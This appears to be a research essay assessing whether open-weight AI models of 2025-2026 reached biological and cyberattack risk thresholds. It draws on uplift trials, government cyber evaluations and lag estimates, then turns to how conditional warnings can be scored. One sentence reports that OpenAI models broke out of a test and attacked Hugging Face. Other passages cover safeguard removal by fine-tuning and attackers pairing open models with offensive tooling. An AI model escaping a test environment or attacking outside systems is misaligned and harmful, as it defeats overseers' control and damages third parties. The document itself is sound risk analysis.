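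Three of the tasks formed the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign on its main measure that AI helped. But so few people completed all three tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, chance could still have explained the difference.

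Other results favoured the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison, because they chose it after the trial in response to how few people had finished.

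The participants' experience suggests that the help was limited because the models, though good at explaining routine procedures, often gave wrong answers when a task required exact genetic sequences or materials. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

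The trial comes close to a direct test of CBRN-3 for the closed models of mid-2025, because most participants had the "basic technical backgrounds" in its definition. But the definition gives no threshold for how much help is significant. A 1.4-fold increase might not count and a 2.6-fold increase probably would, but the trial's results are not precise enough to distinguish between them. The participants also had a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to turn anything into a weapon.

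The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, including VCT, and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers also had scores from experts without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them.

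The trial was small. Ten people without scientific training did the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it, while 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. The main models were again closed, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from the halfway point, Opus 4. Only 11% of the participants used Opus 4, so the trial provides little evidence about that model.

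The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices may have gained much of the benefit by passing on a model's answers. For a threshold about making weapons, the laboratory trial is more relevant, even though its estimate is less precise. Together, the two trials suggest that the AI of mid-2025 made novices much better at answering biology questions and perhaps somewhat better at laboratory work.

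Neither trial was designed to test open-weight models, but the results of both are relevant to them. The open-weight models of the time were weaker than the best closed ones, so they probably would not have helped novices more. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed from closed models. Refusals were apparently not the main obstacle, so an open-weight model without them would probably have had little advantage. The advantage might be larger for someone who openly asked for help with a weapon, or over a closed model behind the new ASL-3 filters.

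### What the general lag implies

Another way to estimate an open-weight model's ability is to find the older closed model it resembles. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by less than a year. Epoch AI later estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*.

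If open-weight models lag four to twelve months behind closed ones, a model of similar ability to Opus 4 would appear between September 2025 and May 2026, and one similar to ChatGPT Agent between November 2025 and July 2026. By this estimate, gpt-oss and the three models OpenAI compared it with were released too early to match either, since all four were public by August 2025. Open-weight models from the last months of 2025 might have reached the level of Opus 4, but only if the lag was near the short end of the range.

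The four-month figure may be too short because, as the newsletter points out, it uses a generous definition of catching up. The gap was also about eight points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. By this measure, one could reasonably call the lag eight months.

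A larger problem is that a general lag may not apply to biology. Even within one field, the lag changes over time. In cyberattacks, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Developers of open-weight models might concentrate on programming, which has more customers, and fall further behind in virology. They might also filter their biological data less than closed developers do, which would keep the gap smaller, though OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini suggests that moderate filtering makes little difference.

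Refusals can also distort the comparison. SecureBio found that two recent closed models refused 35% to 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. If an evaluator marks those refusals as wrong answers, the closed models look weaker than they are and the lag looks shorter. SecureBio corrects for this in its comparisons.

SecureBio has also built a Bio Capabilities Index with the same method as Epoch's general index. A lag calculated from it would be much better evidence than one calculated from biology, mathematics and programming together. The index's public dashboard covers nine companies' models over more than three years and shows that frontier models have overtaken human experts.

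### GLM-5.2 and the other models of 2026

In 2026 an outside group tested an open-weight model's biological abilities against the newest closed ones. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On cyber and biological tasks, it found that the model trailed two leading closed ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. (Dual-use tasks have both legitimate and harmful applications.)

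The finding about ability matters more than the one about refusals, because a determined attacker could have removed any refusals. Answering dual-use questions does not show that a model can help someone build a weapon, since biologists ask such questions for ordinary research.

SaferAI's result suggests that this model lagged about as far behind closed models in biology as it did in general. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored higher on the VCT than every expert and every model SecureBio had tested before. A model a few months behind that level would still be well ahead of the closed models of mid-2025, including Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. CAISI's assessment focused on cyberattacks, security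 and safeguards, so it supports only the comparison of general ability.

GLM-5.2 had therefore probably passed the level at which Anthropic could no longer rule out CBRN-3. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web, although some of its staff helped Tse and colleagues write a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Without published results from Z.ai, outsiders do not know whether it tested for biological uplift or what it found.

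Stronger or newer open-weight models followed, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In November, Reflection AI, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, and compared it with both of these models, as well as GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the text questions of VCT. Reflection AI described Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2 in general but rated its effect on biological risk as "Limited". It thus judged the danger to be small for a model well beyond the closed systems of mid-2025, while Anthropic had applied its strictest safeguards to date to a weaker model. The two companies may have set different standards of proof.

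### Verdicts by model

The verdicts that follow use OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's 2025 definition of CBRN-3 as thresholds. "Shown below" means somebody tried to draw out a model's full biological ability and concluded that the model fell short. "Not ruled out" means nobody has done this convincingly, and the model's test results or general ability leave the question open. "Untested" means the model's published comparisons are only with other open-weight models.

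| Open-weight model | Main evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Malicious fine-tuning by its developer | Shown below High, by OpenAI's unpublished criteria |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (2025) | OpenAI's tests, without fine-tuning | Not ruled out, but probably below |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder (2025) | Meta's comparison of open-weight models | Untested against either threshold |
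| GLM-5.2 (2026) | SaferAI's biological tasks and CAISI's overall comparison | Not ruled out |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | General ability close to or above that of GLM-5.2 | Not ruled out |
| Beam (2026) | Its developer's own tests | Rated "Limited" by its developer, otherwise not ruled out |

None of these models belongs in the category "shown above". To put one there, researchers would need to run a trial like Active Site's on an open-weight model with its refusals removed, using enough participants to detect a twofold effect. Such a trial takes months, and developers will have released better models by the time the results appear. The results of the summer 2025 laboratory trial came out in February 2026, when the models it had tested were already out of date.

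Whether "not ruled out" should have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 depends on where the burden of proof lies. The same would have been true of Opus 4. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have made publication nearly impossible, while the rule Seger and colleagues proposed, read literally, would have allowed it.

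## Did open-weight models reach the cyberattack thresholds?

Open-weight models probably did not reach the cyberattack thresholds in 2025, but they came much closer in 2026. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, and by the autumn attackers were using open-weight models against real organisations. No public evidence shows that such a model has made a catastrophic attack on critical infrastructure possible.

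Seger and colleagues' 2023 threshold, a model that can enable successful cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, is vague. Governments usually count hospitals and phone networks as critical infrastructure along with power stations, so a successful attack could range from the theft of a clinic's records to a regional blackout. A model could also "enable" an attack by making it possible or only by making it cheaper. OpenAI's High level is easier to compare with test results, because a model reaches it by being able to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or to automate the discovery and use of important software flaws.

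### Test results from 2025

In AISI's internal tests, the open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. AISI has published only this range, not scores for each model. By that measure, the best open-weight models of September 2025 would have been about level with closed models from between November 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI rated o3, which came out later, in April 2025, below High in cybersecurity.

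The American centre CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and published detailed scores. It used CVE-Bench, which is built on known flaws in real software, and Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions.

| Model | CVE-Bench (%) | Cybench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
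| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored about 14 points higher on CVE-Bench and no higher on Cybench. On Cybench, gpt-oss did better than Kimi K2 Thinking and slightly better than Opus 4, so which open-weight model of 2025 was best at hacking depends on the test. Progress over the whole year was faster than CAISI's description suggests. DeepSeek released R1 in January, and by November the best open-weight scores were nearly double R1's on CVE-Bench and nearly triple on Cybench.

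Neither test involves getting through a defended network, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could automate whole operations. The gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues came closer to a direct answer, because they also trained the model for cyberattacks and still found it less capable than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High level. Together these results give little reason to think that any open-weight model of 2025 had reached High, let alone a level at which it could help bring down a power grid.

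### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. To calculate the lag, CAISI assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. It chooses the values that best fit the results, assuming that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

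CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

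Cybersecurity makes up only a fifth of this overall score. The rest is programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On CAISI's cyber test, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. V4 Pro did no better than GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model.

DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro roughly level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because it committed to its set of tests before seeing any results, and some of its tasks were not public. The six-month difference between the two estimates shows how much a developer can shorten the apparent lag by choosing the tests.

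### Seventy short tasks and a simulated company

AISI published its own comparison in July 2026. It gave the models 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

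Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. At all four levels of difficulty, it performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had to plan and carry out the attack alone. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed.

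The open-weight models were further behind here. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, but that range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, which was more than seven months behind on the simulated network.

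Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, sees this as part of a wider weakness of open-weight models. He thinks they can look strong but are sometimes worse at generalising. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.) AISI was more cautious, and treated the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

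Like AISI's results on the short tasks, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability near that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 did less well overall, where it resembled a closed model six months older. It refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an attack on a known flaw when CAISI presented this as a technical task.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as having reached its High threshold in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definite proof. If GLM-5.2 is about as good, nobody can rule out that it has reached that threshold too. Nobody can rule out that it is High in biology either.

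Price may matter as much as ability to someone who wants to attack many targets. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was the weakest of these models on the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Kimi K3

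Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the company published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model clearly better than GLM-5.2 and far behind the best American models. The table also uses the more exact scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

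| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed attacks in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks solved at the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Reaching step 17 is less than half the work of completing an attack because, as TechInformed points out, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

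The completed attempt got the most attention. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%, but it does show that the model could complete the attack. AISI had reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, and an open-weight model followed about three months later. This lag was shorter than in any of the institutes' other comparisons, though the open-weight model, with one success in ten attempts, still hadn't caught up with a model that succeeds in seven.

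ExploitBench is relevant to the other part of OpenAI's definition, the discovery and use of important flaws. It contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the level that gives an attacker control of the target. The evaluators tell the model which flaw to use, so the test does not measure discovery. But a model that cannot fully exploit a flaw it is given probably does not meet this part of the definition for software as well protected as Chrome.

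The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Claude models, as Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused it of doing. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have taught Kimi K3 little about hacking. If this explanation is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But the explanation doesn't seem to hold for open-weight models in general, because GLM-5.2 was nearer the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

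### What a network without defenders can show

The Last Ones has no security staff who might notice an intruder, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also planted a route through the network, so every attacker has a way to succeed. The attack starts with the intruder already inside the network.

A test like this can show that a model is able to link many steps into a complete attack without a person's help. It also allows a fair comparison of models, since they all face the same network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Many real organisations have systems like these.

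The result does not show whether Kimi K3 would get through a monitored network. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can restart freely has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but on a monitored network the first failure might alert staff and end the attack. The Last Ones also represents an ordinary company, so success there is weak evidence that Kimi K3 could attack the machinery in a power station or water plant. The result therefore does not show that Kimi K3 reached OpenAI's High level, which requires success against reasonably well-defended targets, or that it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

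In other ways, the tests may understate open-weight models' abilities. AISI didn't optimize its setup for them and thought it had slightly underestimated them. A skilled attacker would surround the model with software that plans the work, stores results and supplies tools. Anthropic expects this software to become the main difference between more and less dangerous attackers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation greatly understates the risk, though Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and benefits if clients are worried.

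### A better-defended network

AISI has since built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI's safeguards were off during the tests. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

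This is much closer to OpenAI's High level than anything an open-weight model has done in a published test. It still falls short of a realistic attack because nobody was defending the network, the network was smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped design Zero Energy, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reports that the agency expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. The measured lags support that forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027.

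That estimate assumes that the lag stays about the same, an assumption AISI warned against. Closed models improved unusually fast from April 2026, and AISI said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. Barry's more recent comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

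| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields together | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
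| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The lag seems to have shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but it is hard to tell whether it has changed since, because Epoch AI's index and AISI's tasks measure different things. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that in November the evaluation company Vals AI found a DeepSeek model only slightly behind Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers to a limited group of users. This suggests a much smaller gap than the institutes' results do, but it may depend heavily on which tasks Vals AI chose.

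An open model can also be just a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on CAISI's cyber tests, but in the same assessment it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, which was two months older. When closed models have just made a jump, the lag is a poor guide to how long open models will take to follow.

### Attacks since September 2026

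Real attackers had started using AI agents before the autumn, but the best-known cases involved closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that had used Claude, and Booz Allen describes it as the first large campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts many open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself.

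In November 2026, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon reported on behalf of the NCSC, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes them as seeing "a marked rise" across several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The attackers combined software that security professionals had built to test their own organisations' defences with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

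The officials stressed that the weaknesses were old and that organisations could have fixed them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports their view that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the officials also wrote of "an uplift in capability", because the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Both statements can be true if AI lets attackers do much more of what they could already do. The attacks were easy to detect, though the officials warned that later tools might be stealthier.

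An earlier NCSC assessment judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. The autumn attacks do not contradict this assessment, since they were automated but not advanced. Zero Energy is harder to reconcile with it, although a simulation without defenders still falls short of an advanced attack on a real target.

### How much of the rise comes from open weights?

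Some AI-assisted attacks probably use open models, but nobody has published enough to show how many. Neither Johnson nor Martin reports a breakdown between open models and resold access. The clearest evidence comes from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that are handing more decisions to AI agents. He told a conference that older models with weak safeguards had worked well enough for many of these groups, and Johnson names DeepSeek's models as an example. Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent, given very simple instructions, found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Johnson does not say which model the attacker used.

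New open-weight models could have contributed to the rise, since Moonshot AI had recently published Kimi K3 and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. But Loui's comments point to older models, which suggests that better attack software, rather than better models, caused much of the rise. The same software works with closed models, so if open-weight models had disappeared in August, some attackers would have switched to resold access to closed ones, perhaps at a higher price and with a greater risk that a developer would notice and cut them off.

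Public cases are also a poor guide to the share of AI-assisted attacks that use open-weight models. Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers used Claude on systems Anthropic controlled. Attackers who run downloaded weights avoid this monitoring, so their attacks are more likely to stay hidden or be recorded as ordinary hacking.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily mean an equal rise in damage. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same rate as the previous October, and attributed most of them to foreign states. If AI were having a large effect, we would expect that rate to rise after September. Johnson reports that the autumn's outages were caused partly by organisations hurrying to fix flaws that AI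 had found, not only by attacks.

### Attacks on critical infrastructure

In 2025, open-weight models did not reach the cyberattack threshold that Seger and colleagues described. They trailed closed models by at least six months, and no known attack on critical infrastructure depended on an open-weight model.

Whether open-weight models reached the level in 2026 depends on how serious an attack has to be to count. Healthcare is critical infrastructure in many countries, and Johnson links to an FBI warning that hackers were using one of the new attack tools against energy, manufacturing and telecommunications companies. Open-weight models have therefore probably helped somebody break into an organisation in one of these sectors, although no published case identifies all three of the victim, the model and what the model contributed. If any such break-in counts, open-weight models probably reached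 the level in the autumn of 2026.

That would be a very generous test of a warning about catastrophe. Nothing has happened on the scale that Seger and colleagues counted as extreme harm. If "enable" means that attackers could not have succeeded without the model, the NCSC's view that the tools offered typical attackers nothing new is further evidence that the threshold has not been reached. The fairest conclusion is therefore that open-weight models have not yet reached the level named in 2023. OpenAI's High level is lower, and the evidence does not rule out that GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the models that followed them reached it.

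The NCSC also seems to regard the worst attacks as still to come. In November its chief executive warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, by November 2028 (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the agency wants the organisations that run this infrastructure to invest far more in security. Because the warning covers closed models as well as open ones, an attack by that date would confirm it but would not show that the attackers had needed published weights.

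## Can a conditional warning be scored?

Forecasters can score a conditional warning only after its condition has been met, and only if the author clearly defined both the condition and the harm. Most of the 2023 warnings about open weights fail at least one of these requirements. If no open-weight model has yet reached the capability level an author had in mind, years without a catastrophe are no evidence either way. Once a model reaches that level, a few more years without a catastrophe will be strong evidence only against authors who said that attacks were likely.

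### Bets that are off

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared conditional statements to bets that are called off if the condition fails. *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) describes a 1928 manuscript that uses a bet on a coin: "if I throw it, it will show heads". The bettor wins if the coin shows heads, loses if it shows tails, and neither wins nor loses if the coin is never thrown. In lectures a few years later, de Finetti gave the example of a bet on a football match that both sides agree to cancel if the match ends in a draw.

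On this view a conditional statement can be true, false or neither. Textbook logic has no third value, and it treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false.

| Condition | Harm | Textbook logic | De Finetti |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comes true | Happens | True | True (bet won) |
| Comes true | Does not happen | False | False (bet lost) |
| Does not come true | Either | True | Neither (bet off) |

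Under the textbook rule, every warning with an unmet condition would be correct, however implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of someone who expects the Republicans to lose an election. Under the rule, that person would have to think it likely that, if the Republicans win, they will double income tax. Being "right so far" in this sense therefore doesn't support the warnings, but critics cannot call them wrong yet either.

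People can still look for evidence about a conditional warning when its condition is never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock." If nobody touches the wire, many philosophers would still call the remark true if the wire was live, which an electrician could check with a meter. Researchers can examine warnings about open weights in a similar way, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. The result may make a warning more or less believable, but it doesn't amount to a score.

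De Finetti also showed how conditional and ordinary probabilities must fit together. Suppose an author thinks there is a 50% chance that an open-weight model will reach some level by 2028, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe if one does. The author is then committed to a 5% chance that both will happen. Anyone whose probabilities don't fit together can be persuaded to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An author who gives both figures has therefore also made an ordinary forecast, which can be scored even if no model reaches that level by 2028.

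### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The scorer does the same calculation for a conditional forecast if its condition comes true, and otherwise leaves the forecast out.

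An invented example shows why leaving it out matters. Three people each make ten forecasts, one for each of ten skills, in the form "If an open-weight model reaches this level by 2027, someone will use it in a major attack within a year." One always gives a probability of 5%, another 20%, and the third 90%. Four of the ten conditions come true, and one attack follows. The person who said 20% scores 0.04 three times and 0.64 once, an average of 0.19.

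| Probability given | Average, leaving out the six void forecasts | Average, counting them as "no attack" | Average, counting them as correct warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

An attack followed in one case out of four, so 20% was the closest of the three forecasts. It gets the best score if the scorer leaves out the void forecasts. If the scorer counts them as failed predictions, the person who said 5% wins. Critics make this mistake when they treat each harmless model as another false alarm. If the scorer follows textbook logic and counts the void forecasts as correct, the person who said 90% wins, even though that forecast was badly wrong in the cases that could be checked.

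A single score means little, because telling good forecasters from bad ones requires many forecasts, and there have been few catastrophes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack in the next five years at 50%. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

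Leaving out void forecasts also rewards people for choosing conditions that never come true, because those forecasts can't get a bad score. One remedy is to have them forecast the condition too. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, for example, gives median dates for when AI would be able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons (late 2025), help experts develop novel ones (late 2026), and enable novices to develop novel ones (early 2028). These dates make the forecast much easier to test, but "help" is vague, so a trial that found a small benefit for novices could count for or against the first date.

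### Vague conditions, missing dates and moving thresholds

Righetti says how researchers could tell that AI had crossed two thresholds, rather than relying on a vague condition such as "powerful enough". For laboratory skills, a randomised trial would have to find that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus such as influenza. For planning, a panel of experts would have to judge that AI helps people write satisfactory plans for a biological attack. Someone who rejected Righetti's forecast of the consequences could still agree on whether AI had crossed these thresholds. None of the 2023 warnings in the sample is this precise.

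Authors who set no date can always say the catastrophe is still to come, but even dated forecasts can take decades to check. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and to the list of nuclear powers. Researchers could not settle all the answers until 2022. That is too slow for a debate about models that developers replace every few months.

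A threshold can also change between the warning and the test, as Anthropic's did between 2025 and 2026. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss as based on "a moving target". OpenAI had partly compared its model with those already available, and each new release changes that set. The fairest way to score an old warning is to use the definition its author had in mind, or the nearest one that existed at the time.

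### Precautions and excuses

A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. If a developer keeps a dangerous model closed because of a warning, no attacker downloads it, and critics can say that nothing happened. Sometimes later events still show whether the warning was right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says "If you go in you will get hurt", the listener stays outside, and the roof collapses, so the speaker can fairly say "I told you so."

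If a developer kept a model closed, the nearest equivalent would be a trial showing that the model helped novices a great deal. That would show only that part of the warning was right. No safe experiment can show whether terrorists would then have tried to start a pandemic, or whether the police would have caught them.

The argument that precautions prevented a catastrophe is weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones. Developers have kept publishing stronger open models, so a general halt in publication cannot explain why no catastrophe has occurred. A defender can still credit the warnings with better safeguards on closed models, or with the care OpenAI took over gpt-oss.

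Forecasters who are wrong often find reasons not to count the miss. Tetlock recorded many of these reasons in his 2005 book on expert political judgement. The investment research site CXO Advisory lists three in its summary: the forecast was only off on timing, it nearly came true, or the forecaster was unlucky. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost none made the same allowance for rivals.

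The excuse most relevant to open-weight warnings is that only the timing was wrong, because a warning without a date always allows it. Whether it is merely an excuse depends on when the author first said the warning was about future models. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not claim existing models were already too risky. Gopal and colleagues added the word "future" to their title within days, long before anyone could have said that a forecast had failed. Someone who called Llama 2 a catastrophe in 2023 and now says they meant its successors would deserve much less patience.

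Collins also reports that Tetlock's experts said they had made "the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. This can be a good reason for a false alarm. If missing a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to raise the alarm whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 1%, and nearly all alarms raised near that level will be false. But this defence works only for people who said the danger was unlikely and worth guarding against anyway, not for those who said an attack was probable. Tetlock changed the scoring to allow for such arguments, and the experts who relied on them still did worse than the others.

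### Acting on a warning without a date

Defenders can reply that a warning is meant to help people prepare, which doesn't require a date. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei told senators to "skate to where the puck is going" and make policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years. A homeowner doesn't need to know what year a fire will happen to buy insurance, only that the chance is high enough to justify the premium.

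*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, uses an undated warning in this way. Its author argues that most of the defences AI companies propose do not work for open models. The author does not support regulating open-source AI today, and wants people to look for alternatives to regulation before the risks become extreme. That advice would be sensible even if the author were wrong by several years about when that will happen.

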